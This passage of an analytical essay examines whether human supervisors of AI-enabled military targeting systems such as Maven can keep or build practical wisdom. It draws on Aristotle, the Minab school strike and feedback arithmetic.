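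On mercy, they appeal to evidence. In their abstract, they claim that the martial virtues still play a crucial role in ethical decisions, "as the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine has clearly demonstrated". The paper supports this with one event. In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered his capture, and the Ukrainians then guided him to their lines. The pilot who had first made contact told reporters that although Anitin was an enemy, "I still felt sorry for him".

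This single case with a good outcome is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and it doesn't show how often pilots kill people who are trying to surrender. Officers made the final decision, though the pilots' hesitation gave them time to make it. The law of war also protects a soldier who is clearly surrendering, so sparing him may have been a duty rather than mercy in Sparrow's sense, and armies have practical reasons to take prisoners. The pilots may also have been in danger themselves. Rebera and Wood acknowledge in a note that Ukrainian drone pilots work close to the front and face a near constant risk of death.

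The pilot's remark is evidence against the strongest version of Sparrow's doubt, that no camera could ever sustain compassion. Sparrow could reply that pity felt through a screen is not real pity, but then it is hard to see what evidence would persuade him. Biggar also thinks that seeing the enemy may be enough to restrain pilots, since a drone's cameras can bring them almost face to face with the target. If so, much depends on what supervisors see. A commander who only sets limits before launch does not see the targets, and a reviewer with 20 seconds for each name has little chance to feel sorry for anyone.

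Biggar goes further and says that remote pilots are "differently skilled, not de-skilled". They do not develop physical courage, but fear and anger distort their judgment less, and they gain prudence through years of making decisions. He offers this as an answer to Vallor, and it is a good one where the pilot decides, but it does not address her main worry, which is about soldiers who no longer decide.

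### Sorting the proposed virtues

Rebera and Wood accept that some parts of practical wisdom become more important with distance. Someone out of danger may have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain, and whether a machine's assessment of this is any good. Their proposals and Olsthoorn's, along with the ordinary demands of supervision, suggest five traits that the lieutenant at her screen would need: vigilance, calibrated trust, willingness to override, intellectual humility and knowledge of her own limits. Calling them all virtues hides large differences between them.

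Aristotle's ethics offers two useful tests. He placed each virtue of character between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. He also distinguished skills from virtues by what a deliberate mistake shows about a person. Someone who misspells a word on purpose is no worse a speller, but someone who cheats people on purpose is not a just person. An intellectual virtue, such as open-mindedness, is a settled disposition to seek the truth well, and does not require good intentions toward other people.

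#### Vigilance

A vigilant supervisor stays alert through long, uneventful hours. She also keeps questioning the tools she relies on and remembers their weaknesses, which Rebera and Wood call epistemic vigilance. A supervisor with too little vigilance approves requests without reading them, while one with too much may wear herself out by treating every request as equally suspect before a mistaken one arrives, or may launch an interceptor too late to stop a rocket.

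Staying alert is largely a capacity, and experiments can measure how long people can do it. It can also serve bad ends, since a guard in a prison camp may be as watchful as a nurse. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, makes the same point about discipline and obedience in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019), citing obedient members of the SS. Epistemic vigilance has a better claim to be an intellectual virtue, because it aims at the truth about the machine. A supervisor's reason for being alert or vigilant could make either one moral. One supervisor keeps looking at trucks because there may be a family in one, while another does so because she expects an audit and stops when the audits do.

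#### Calibrated trust

The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. They define it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A supervisor who trusts the machine more than that (overtrust) approves a strike on the vegetable truck, and one who trusts it less (distrust) vetoes a correct warning about a rocket.

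Calibrated trust is the most measurable of the five traits, because armed forces can check a supervisor's trust against the machine's record. It is also the least moral, because a saboteur who wanted the weapon to hit civilians would need it too, to know exactly when the weapon errs. By Aristotle's test, that makes it a skill rather than a virtue, though a good supervisor has a duty to acquire it, as a surgeon has a duty to learn anatomy.

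Rebera and Wood include one element that goes beyond skill, which is testimonial justice. The idea comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker and means giving a speaker the credibility she deserves. Rebera and Wood expect officers to believe software too readily and their subordinates too little. A lieutenant who ignores a corporal's doubts about the truck because the software reports high confidence may be miscalibrated, but she may also be treating the corporal unfairly.

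The usual advice for acquiring calibrated trust is to get to know the machine. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think an operator can do this even with a system whose workings nobody can see, much as she gets to know a new colleague or a handler gets to know an animal. She learns what it can do and which signs suggest that it is near the limit of its ability. But these systems can change faster than colleagues do. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain them within months or weeks, too fast for a full review of each version, and that users may not know what kinds of mistake to expect. A supervisor's feel for the system may be out of date after an update, and it is least reliable in new conditions, where she needs it most.

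#### Willingness to override

The case for moral virtue is strongest when it comes to overriding. Olsthoorn gives an example from Peter Lee's work, in which an acting sergeant was on her first day supervising a Reaper crew. The crew's target, a member of the Taliban, was riding a motorbike with what everyone else in the room took to be a parcel on the back seat. She insisted that it was a child, and she was right. Olsthoorn adds that she would have been just as courageous if it had been a parcel, though she might then have found it harder to speak up the next time.

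Chapa describes another Reaper crew that was supporting friendly troops as they cleared a village in 2015. A controller on the ground asked the crew to attack a group of fighters. The sensor operator thought the fighters' tactics, clothing and weapons looked too organised for the enemy the crew usually saw in such villages. The controller confirmed the target two or three times, but the pilot still refused to fire. About ten minutes later, the controller realised the fighters were troops from his own side.

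In both stories the operators turned out to be right, and ethics teachers have less reason to collect cases in which a refusal let an enemy escape and kill someone. The operators also stood up to other people, not to a machine. A machine cannot despise or punish anyone, so overruling it takes moral courage only if the supervisor expects trouble from the people who trust it, and how much she can expect varies from unit to unit.

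A supervisor with too little courage is servile and lets a strike go ahead because objecting would be awkward. At the other extreme, an obstinate supervisor overrules the machine to show that she is in charge or because she dislikes it, and may mistake this for integrity. Rebera and Wood note that passing up a strike may also endanger allied troops or civilians, so courage does little good without the judgment to know when to use it. The crew's judgment in 2015 came from having watched many such villages, the kind of experience Vallor fears supervisors will lack. An equally brave recruit who had only ever approved the software's proposals might not have noticed anything odd.

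#### Intellectual humility

Rebera and Wood want operators to balance intellectual humility with "epistemic autonomy", the readiness to think for oneself. A humble supervisor accepts that the software may be better than she is at picking out vehicles at night, but stays sceptical where it is weaker, above all in decisions that require moral understanding. An operator who lacks humility is arrogant and mistakes her hunches for knowledge, while one who has too much humility, or no autonomy to balance it, reasons that the machine's sensors are better than her eyes and stops forming her own opinions.

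Humility is an old intellectual virtue, but a supervisor can have it and still not know who is right. It leads an expert to recheck her first impression and a novice to defer to the machine, and the novice's deference looks just like automation bias. Wood and Rebera also list "algorithmic literacy" among the intellectual virtues, but that is knowledge the armed forces can teach in a course.

#### Knowledge of one's own limits

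A supervisor should also know when she is too tired, angry or inexperienced to decide well. Wood and Rebera say that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". The vices are bravado, as when she stays at the console for another shift, and timidity, as when she hands over decisions she could make herself. Self-knowledge is an intellectual trait, but acting on it takes honesty, and courage in an organisation that admires stamina, so the trait also has a strong moral side.

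It also tends to fail when she needs it, because exhaustion impairs her ability to recognize that she is exhausted. Wood and Rebera therefore argue that superiors should know their subordinates well enough to take decisions away from someone who is in distress or lacks the necessary character. This is a sensible safeguard, but part of the virtue then has to belong to the superior, who may be just as tired.

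### Judgment as a finite resource

Wood and Rebera use the idea of limits to develop a rule for when to hand decisions to an opaque system, one whose users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. They treat judgment as a resource. Each person has a limited amount in a given period, which fatigue, stress and overload reduce and rest restores. A veteran uses less of it on a given decision than a novice, because experience makes the answer easier to see. Wood and Rebera base this on the ordinary experience of command rather than on experiments.

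Their default is not to use an opaque system. A commander should consider one only if she expects that she would otherwise exhaust the judgment she needs for her current tasks and could not recover enough in time for the next ones. Even then, she should first look for a more predictable system or a subordinate who could take on some of the work.

In their main example, an adversary has not declared hostilities or attacked, but is mobilising manned and unmanned air and ground forces on a large scale. The commander feels able to direct the defence as things stand, but believes she will lose control if the enemy adds another type of threat, opens another front or starts sabotage behind her lines. Her predictable systems can't relieve her enough, and her superiors and subordinates have no capacity to spare.

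If she becomes overloaded and carries on alone, her decisions will get worse. She may not notice the small lapses at first, but they can add up to serious mistakes and deaths. She can instead hand over part of the work. A system could analyse surveillance data on possible targets across her whole area, or launch interceptors when preset conditions are met. She could also let an autonomous system find and attack a limited class of targets on its own, such as incoming missiles and drones. Choosing among these options and setting the systems' limits also uses up judgment. No general rule can tell her when she has reached her own limit, so Wood and Rebera think the decision depends on her honesty about herself and her courage to admit that she needs help.

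One worry is that a commander who always saves her judgment will never exercise it. Wood and Rebera respond by imagining a "judgment meter" that falls from 100 to 0 as she uses her judgment. If she has delegated anything to an opaque system, the meter should be close to 0 by the end of the mission or the day. If it isn't, she delegated too early and should reflect on how to do better next time. On this view, a commander who delegates well hands over decisions only when she is already using all the judgment she has, so her judgment still gets plenty of exercise.

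This is risky advice for a single day, because a commander whose meter is near zero at dusk has nothing left for an attack at night. A prudent officer keeps a reserve, but the meter reads the same whether the officer is doing that or delegating unnecessarily.

Commanders exercise several kinds of judgment, and over a career they may lose practice at one of them. Wood and Rebera concede that one type of task may always be the first handed to machines, and that there is no "clear and surefire method" of preventing the loss of that skill. They also think commanders should often give priority to the system that frees the most judgment. Deciding who is a legitimate target takes a great deal of judgment, so it is likely to be handed over early, yet it is the practice Vallor most wants soldiers to keep. A commander could exhaust herself every day allocating interceptors and troops and still go a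 year without judging a target herself. Wood and Rebera hope that commanders will benefit from reflecting on their own declining abilities, and that they may reskill from technical to "humanistic" skills. But choosing targets is itself a moral task, so losing practice at it would not be a purely technical loss.

The rule also works worst for novices. Decisions take more effort for them, so they reach their limit sooner and may delegate sooner than a veteran would. Those who most need practice would then get the least. Wood and Rebera say that inexperienced users should, if possible, put off using an opaque system until they have learned enough to judge when and within what limits to deploy it. That often won't be possible in the emergencies for which Wood and Rebera reserve such systems.

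The rule also assumes that the person who needs the practice decides whether to use the machine. Commanders often do, but the lieutenant does not, because the weapon is already running when her shift begins and supervising it is her whole job. If fighting becomes so fast that every commander is overloaded every day, the exception will become routine.

The proposal is more useful as a training rule for quiet periods. If commanders took the default seriously, they and their staffs would identify and assess targets themselves whenever they had the capacity, and hand the work to the machine only under pressure. They would keep up some practice and find out how often they and the system disagreed. But they would practice mostly on quiet days, and the hardest cases would still go to the machine.

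## The case that moral judgment moves to engineers, analysts and institutions

Some argue that most of the moral judgment no longer happens at the console. On this view, engineers, analysts and lawyers have made much of the decision about the truck before the lieutenant's shift begins, so the judgment soldiers used to exercise has moved to them rather than being lost or renewed in her.

Hovd writes that, from an institution's point of view, it is largely unproblematic if ethical knowledge that professionals used to hold as know-how is now built into the design of their technology and the structure of their organisation. Prescribing software that blocks dangerous doses protects patients from a tired doctor's mistakes, and the patients have little reason to mind if she remembers fewer doses than her predecessors did. Braverman would have objected on the doctor's behalf, since he thought workers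 gained nothing when managers and engineers took over their knowledge. Hovd replies that an army exists to secure a common good, so what matters most is whether the army as a whole still knows how to act well.

### Maven and the smaller targeting cell

The Maven Smart System is a well-documented American example of spreading targeting decisions across many people. It grew out of a team the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, and the data company Palantir became the main supplier of its interface. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, highlights possible targets for analysts, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

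*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it concerns efficiency, so it does not show that 20 people would protect civilians as well as 2,000 did. Press accounts have since exaggerated it. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, presents the staff cut as having happened in the 2026 war with Iran.

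American forces did use Maven in that war. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, during which the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. By the third week the total had passed 6,000, according to Central Command figures relayed by Money.bg. Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon has since made Maven a formal program of record, meaning a standing program rather than an experiment, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

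### One strike, step by step

Suppose the lieutenant's truck reaches her through a system like Maven.

The first people to make a moral choice about an autonomous weapon are the labellers. Computer vision software learns from images that people have marked by hand, and Project Maven had 150,000 such images by December 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. The labellers work from a list of categories and instructions for doubtful images, which someone else may have written. If the list has "military truck" and "civilian truck" but nothing for a farm truck with a rifle in the cab, a labeller has to choose one of the two, and her choice will affect farmers she never sees.

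Next, engineers usually set a threshold after testing, though an officer may ask for a different one. The software scores each vehicle on how closely it resembles a military one and flags those above the threshold. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass through a district in a day and 50 are military. A low threshold might flag 48 of the 50, along with 95 civilian vehicles. A high one might flag 35 military and 5 civilian vehicles, and miss 15 military vehicles that could go on to kill friendly troops.

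The better setting depends on how well people check the flags. If they catch nine in ten of the civilian vehicles, the low setting sends about ten a day towards attack and the high setting about one every two days. If they are rushed and catch only half, the low setting sends nearly 50 a day. Whoever picks the threshold must therefore guess how carefully someone else will check. The lieutenant may assume the software has already removed the doubtful cases.

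An intelligence analyst then decides whether the flagged truck is worth nominating as a target, and how long to study it first. Ranking matters too, because a commander who sees only the top of a list never considers the rest. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, calls this a "triage trap", in which the software narrows the options before anyone with authority looks at them.

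A military lawyer reviewing a proposed strike on a truck asks whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. That takes judgment, since someone has to estimate who is on the road and how much destroying the truck would help. When software has drafted the justification, the lawyer starts from a finished argument for the strike and has to look for what it leaves out.

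British practice adds a policy adviser. In the essay's account of UK doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether they should. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is responsible for scores of deaths and is about to move to an unknown place. He is a lawful target, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end them. The policy adviser may have only minutes to consider whether to strike, and no software setting can settle the question.

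The lieutenant then approves or refuses the strike, or waits for another look. She decides whether the information she has received justifies killing the people in this truck now, and she takes responsibility for that decision. Military commanders put great weight on it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that during the Iran war humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

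After the strike, analysts assess the damage, and Maven can store their findings. The analysts choose whether to look for dead civilians as well as a destroyed truck, and whom to tell. If the findings never reach the labeller, the engineer or the lieutenant, none of them learns from any mistake.

The labeller and the engineer judge kinds of vehicle, but the lieutenant has to judge a particular vehicle. Practical wisdom concerns the particular case, so a well-chosen threshold does not replace it, however many lives it saves. But deciding well for a whole class of cases is also a moral achievement, like drafting a good law. Hovd argues that an institution joins the two kinds of judgment.

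### Hovd on virtue and institutions

Hovd follows Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who thought that rulers and the people they rule need different kinds of prudence. A commander needs to give good orders, and a soldier needs to carry them out well, which includes considering whether an order serves the common good. That good is the safety and independence of a political community, which nobody can secure alone. Hovd concludes that military prudence is ordinary prudence exercised through a role in an institution. He defines an institution as an organisation of distinct roles, with shared ends, formal rules, informal customs and supporting equipment.

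Hovd therefore treats the role as part of the virtue, just as the laces are part of any description of the skill of tying shoelaces. He also borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if she relies on it in the right way. An army might similarly extend its members' thinking through staff procedures and law that let an officer reach judgments she could not reach alone. Hovd admits that this idea needs much more work, but his argument about deskilling needs only the weaker claim that acting well in a role depends on what the institution can do.

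If that is so, a soldier can become less able to act well without changing. Hovd compares this to basketball. In 1951 the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet. Very tall players such as George Mikan lost some of their advantage, though their height and skill had not changed.

Hovd expects autonomous weapons to have a similar effect on armed forces, because their numbers can grow without more people. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that an army could do a million times more killing by buying a million times more weapons, since they need no individual supervision. Armies are limited by the supply of recruits, who are scarcer than money, and the death of a country's own soldiers is one of the strongest political limits on its use of force. Weapons that need few soldiers weaken both limits. Officers with unchanged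 characters may then be running a campaign on a scale none of them has learned to judge.

Hovd's historical example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones did not in themselves break the law of war, and that the United States had been attacking enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd thinks considering the weapon by itself hides the scale of its use. Drones were cheap and put no pilot at risk, so the United States could carry out many more strikes, and whole communities lived with armed aircraft loitering overhead. Each strike might have been proportionate while the campaign terrorised people who had done nothing. An operator watching one house could not have noticed this, so Hovd thinks military leaders are more at risk of deskilling than operators.

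"Deskilling" is an odd word for this, because Mikan kept his skills but lost an advantage, and Hovd's officers kept theirs but now have a job that requires more. More practice at judging single strikes, which Vallor would want, does not teach anyone to judge a campaign of thousands. Someone has to be given that job and the information to do it. The drone example supports the claim that making force easier to use leads to more of it, but it is limited as evidence about autonomy because every drone still had a crew. Hovd does not measure how much harm comes from the greater use of force and how much from lost practice, so his view that the institution is the likelier source of trouble remains a judgment.

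His view also depends more on Vallor's than he acknowledges. Armies promote their leaders from within, so a lieutenant who spends her twenties approving requests may be a colonel at 45. If her early postings taught her little about judging the use of force, the leadership that Hovd worries about will also know little about it.

### Ferdman on environments that deskill

Hovd attributes deskilling to institutions, and *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) does the same for AI in general. Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, says that people usually treat deskilling as a personal failing, as if willpower were enough to keep thinking for oneself. In her view, people develop abilities in response to what their surroundings invite them to do. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few occasions to use an ability and discourages people from seeking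 more. Expecting people to resist such an environment by effort alone, she argues, means expecting them to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from Mitcham.

Her account of how people become skilled explains why. A skilled person starts an activity herself and adjusts it as it unfolds, while someone acting from habit responds to a prompt. A mentor teaches both the technique and why it is worth having. Learners are unlikely to value a skill if nobody around them does. Meeting in person also helps, particularly with moral abilities, because people recognise others as moral beings more easily face to face.

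Ferdman's example is an AI assistant that plans its user's day, but her criteria also fit the targeting cell well. The lieutenant responds to requests she did not start. She can refuse one or ask a question, but the screen prompts her to approve it and move on to the next. She also has fewer experienced people to learn from in a cell of 20 than she would in a cell of 2,000. Telling her to be more conscientious would change none of this, but her superiors could change the queue, the staffing or the time allowed.

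Ferdman is less comfortable than Hovd with knowledge passing from people into systems. She accepts that some skills can disappear harmlessly, as basket-weaving has in many places, but she thinks the capacity for moral judgment is part of a good human life. In her view, a lieutenant who loses it is worse off even if the army's strikes become more accurate. She makes an exception for people who hand over one activity but use the same capacities in another, so an officer who supervises a weapon two days a week and plans operations the rest of the time may lose nothing.

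### Whether the institution can hold the judgment

Moral judgment can move from soldiers to other people only if those people can exercise it. Engineers are a doubtful choice because, as Vallor points out, they get no practice in using force. They are also less accountable, since a soldier is subject to military law and may answer personally for an unlawful attack, while an engineer at a software company answers mainly to her employer and can resign.

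Maven's engineers were closer to the fighting than this suggests. Probasco describes company engineers who worked beside soldiers in exercises, deployed abroad with the corps, and felt strongly connected to its mission. This closeness probably made the software more useful, but it would not necessarily make the engineers more careful about civilians, whom they did not meet.

Probasco also describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and went to the developers, who improved it. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms when accuracy fell. This is the best evidence that engineers and soldiers can share judgment well, but it worked because the soldiers could tell that the software was wrong. Users who had only ever seen the highlighted images might not have noticed, so the arrangement relies on the skill that Vallor fears soldiers will lose.

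Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, has a more basic objection to the idea that moral judgment moves to engineers. She argues that responsibility is a relation between people, in which someone answers to those her actions affect and regards them as human beings. Projects to build "responsibility by design" into weapons mostly aim at compliance with the law, and not everything lawful is ethical. A defender of the idea can answer that the engineer remains responsible for the threshold, even if the threshold itself cannot be responsible for anything. But the engineer chose it for vehicles in general, and it's hard to see how she could answer to the family in one of them.

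Analysts have practice in judging targets, but each sees only part of the picture. The consequences can be deadly, as when the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's ideological army, but a wall had separated the two since about 2016, and the school had its own website.

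According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by The New Indian Express, an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). So somebody in the institution had seen the decisive fact more than six years before the strike, but that information never reached the people who ordered it.

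The evidence about AI's role is incomplete. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. But those accounts come from unnamed officials, and the department had not published the investigators' report as of late October 2026. Military Times reports that former officers told Semafor humans were at fault for giving Maven outdated data. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. None of this shows that the approving officers had lost their moral skill. Anyone with a recent picture and time to look at it could have recognised a playground, but information did not pass between the people who each had some of it.

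*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), a paper on education, calls this kind of failure "capacity dissolution". Each person in a chain assumes that someone else still understands the work, and the person at the end receives only the finished result. The database's users could assume that analysts kept it up to date, and the approving officer could assume that someone had checked the site.

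An institution may also be slow to notice what it has lost. Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* argues that a person who leans too hard on a tool can feel it and stop, while an organisation records the savings at once and discovers the loss later. This overestimates individuals, since an officer who sincerely trusts the software feels no loss. But the point about savings is sound, and paying 20 salaries instead of 2,000 would be a very visible saving. There is some evidence from civilian work. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* reports that researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied an accounting firm where reliance on automation left staff less competent and less able to assess the automation's output.

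### Staffs and lawyers before AI

Defenders of this shift can reply that lethal judgment was already shared. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders divided the work long before Maven. The Iraq cell of 2003 had more than 2,000 staff, and no single member made the whole decision to strike anything. Few people concluded that a general lacked virtue because he relied on a staff. Human staffs also make terrible mistakes, as in the erroneous US strike in Kabul in 2021, when people did the analysis.

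This reply shows that sharing judgment doesn't destroy it. It also corrects the flattering picture of a past in which one experienced soldier weighed everything. But it depends on advantages that the older staffs had. More people looked at each case and could raise doubts, and they left behind human reasoning that others could follow. After the Kabul strike, as War on the Rocks points out, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Nobody can do the same for a nomination when it is impossible to trace how the software produced it.

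The other difference is time. A thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each, by the essay's calculation. That figure overstates the pressure if several teams worked in parallel or chose many of the targets before the war, but a lawyer who must clear hundreds of targets in a day is still doing a different job from one who must clear a dozen.

The essay proposes redesigning oversight rather than slowing everything to the old pace. Software could look for precedents, flag allies' concerns, or generate legal and ethical objections to each proposed strike. A program that searched every intelligence system for signs of civilian use might have found the 2019 observation about Minab. But it could not find facts that nobody had recorded, and officers could come to rely on the absence of a warning.

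The plan also needs people in the jobs to which judgment has moved. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution in September 2026 to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth. The resolution accuses Hegseth of removing the most senior military lawyers and dismantling the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm before the Minab strike. These are a political opponent's allegations, not findings. If they are right, the Pentagon was cutting the staff that shared judgment depends on while it raised the number of strikes they had to check.

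## Whether approving and vetoing can build practical wisdom

Someone like the lieutenant still approves or vetoes the strike, however an armed force divides the work of targeting. If years of doing this teach her to see what matters in a doubtful case, supervisors can learn on the job, and Vallor is wrong that they first need experience making such decisions themselves. If not, armed forces will have to give them practice elsewhere. The answer depends largely on what practice must involve to form character.

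### What practice must contain

Aristotle says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just or brave the same way they learn to build houses or play the lyre, by doing it. But he adds that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need a teacher. A thousand approvals could make the lieutenant more prudent or more careless, depending on how she makes them and whether anyone corrects her.

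Aristotle thought that no rule settles particular cases, so people have to judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. People therefore need practice with varied cases. A lieutenant who has only seen trucks on one desert road may know that road well and still judge poorly in a town.

The learner also has to choose for herself. Aristotle says that someone can produce a grammatical sentence "by chance or at the suggestion of another" without being a grammarian. A lieutenant who approves a correct recommendation may be in the same position, because the answer was on her screen before she had thought about the case. She needs enough time and information to reach her own view, and superiors who will accept a refusal. Aristotle also treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of character. By that test, an officer who vetoes a doubtful strike but is mainly bothered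 by the delay to the queue has not yet fully developed the right character.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas argues that virtue resembles only those skills that involve both a "need to learn" and a "drive to aspire". According to Stonestreet's review of the book, Annas holds that learners must understand the reasons behind what their teachers do, because otherwise they can't decide correctly in new situations. Experts may act without deliberating, but they can explain afterwards why they acted as they did. In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes, Annas contrasts such skills with everyday routines like getting to work, which someone who has commuted for ten years does quickly and reliably but without trying to improve.

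Research on expertise supports this distinction. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, reports that people usually reach an acceptable standard, after which more experience does not necessarily improve them. Improvement takes what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which people attempt things they cannot yet do, seek feedback and work on particular mistakes. They also have to learn to assess themselves, since a coach will not always be there.

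The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from different traditions, his studying errors of judgment and Klein's studying experts at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. That learning takes long practice and quick, clear feedback. The environment can be uncertain, as in poker and warfare, where they say good moves still reliably improve the odds. They also warn that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right.

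These conditions concern accuracy, but practical wisdom requires more than that. The lieutenant can learn from quick feedback that the truck carried ammunition, but to learn whether destroying it was worth the lives of two people standing nearby, she needs to discuss the case with someone whose judgment is better than hers. She therefore needs both a good supply of facts and a good teacher.

### What each job offers

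Remote pilots have the best opportunities to learn. A Reaper crew may follow one man for weeks and stay overhead after the strike, so it can see who comes to the house and how many people died. The crew Joseph Chapa describes, which refused to fire in 2015, met nearly every condition for learning. It had long experience and a real choice, could explain its reasons, and learned the truth within minutes.

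Even so, video of the aftermath corrects only some errors. It may reveal a child's body, but a farmer mistaken for a fighter looks much the same from the air after the strike as before. This may help explain how American crews carried out so many signature strikes without learning to recognise when a pattern of behaviour had misled them.

An officer who approves or vetoes proposed targets sees many cases, but the software has already picked out the features that seemed to matter, so she gets less practice in noticing them. The software also falls short of Annas's standard for teaching, because a confidence score of 93 percent is not a reason she could apply to another case. A senior officer could supply reasons by reviewing a few of her decisions with her each week, if the armed force gave them the time.

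An operator can also lose her choice when there are too many targets to review. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece about Ukraine, argues that human approval can then survive in name only. An approver in that position is repeating a movement, and Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones.

Some civilian professions have a similar problem. Collins, in *Expertise*, notes that recruiters and admissions officers usually do not see how their choices turn out, and that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Simple algorithms have outperformed experts mostly in fields that lack either regularity or feedback. People in these professions may decide thousands of cases over a career, so making many decisions is poor evidence that the lieutenant is learning.

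An officer on the loop gets clearer feedback in some postings. In an interview in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. When too many missiles approach at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that finds and hits them. Missiles behave fairly predictably and the crew soon knows whether the gun hit them, so an operator could develop sound intuitions about when to rely on the algorithm. But few of these cases require deciding whom to spare, so the operator could become excellent at the job with almost no practice in restraint before an unexpected aircraft appears.

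The supervisor's inaction is also hard to interpret. If she lets the weapon run for eight hours, she may have practiced her judgment by assessing each engagement and agreeing with it, or she may have stopped paying attention.

A commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch has more time to think and more people to consult. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Department of War to define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. On that view, planning could provide much of the practice that forms a good commander.

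Planning offers real choices and reasons, but weak feedback. Horowitz describes a pilot who launches a missile that homes in on enemy radar, with no human control after launch. The radar could be on top of a school. Unless someone finds out what the missile hit and tells the pilot, he may make the same assumption next time. A commander who permits attacks on all trucks in a district and receives only a count of those destroyed has the same problem.

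### A better machine can teach its supervisor less

How much a supervisor learns depends partly on how accurate the machine is. Suppose the lieutenant reviews 100 recommendations a day and later learns the truth about one in ten, whether she approved or vetoed them. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, it makes five mistakes a day, and she hears about one every two days on average. The time between these lessons grows quickly as the machine improves.

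| Machine is right | Mistakes per day | Mistakes she learns of per day | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |

If she works 200 days a year, she learns of 100 mistakes by the worst of these machines and two by the best. Two mistakes are too few to show her what kinds of mistake the machine makes. If one involved a vegetable truck at dawn and the other an unmarked ambulance, she wouldn't know which kind to expect again.

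Feedback would also reward deference. Over 100 days with the best machine, she learns the truth about 1,000 cases, and the machine was right in 999. A colleague who approves every case without reading it would get the same encouraging reports as one who studies every case and approves it. Ringquist and Thompson's fear that officers will form a habit of deference is strongest here, because officers would keep seeing deference work.

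The assumption that the supervisor learns the truth about one case in ten, whatever she decides, is generous. When she vetoes a strike on a truck, the truck drives away and often nobody finds out what it was carrying. When she approves one, the explosion may destroy the evidence. She is also more likely to get reports from the ground about some mistakes than others, so even fairly frequent feedback could mislead her.

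None of this is a reason to prefer a worse machine. Suppose the lieutenant with the 95 percent machine learned to catch nine in ten of its mistakes. One would still get past her every two days. With the 99.9 percent machine, a supervisor who caught nothing would let through only one every ten days. Civilians on that road are safer with the better machine as long as it keeps working that well.

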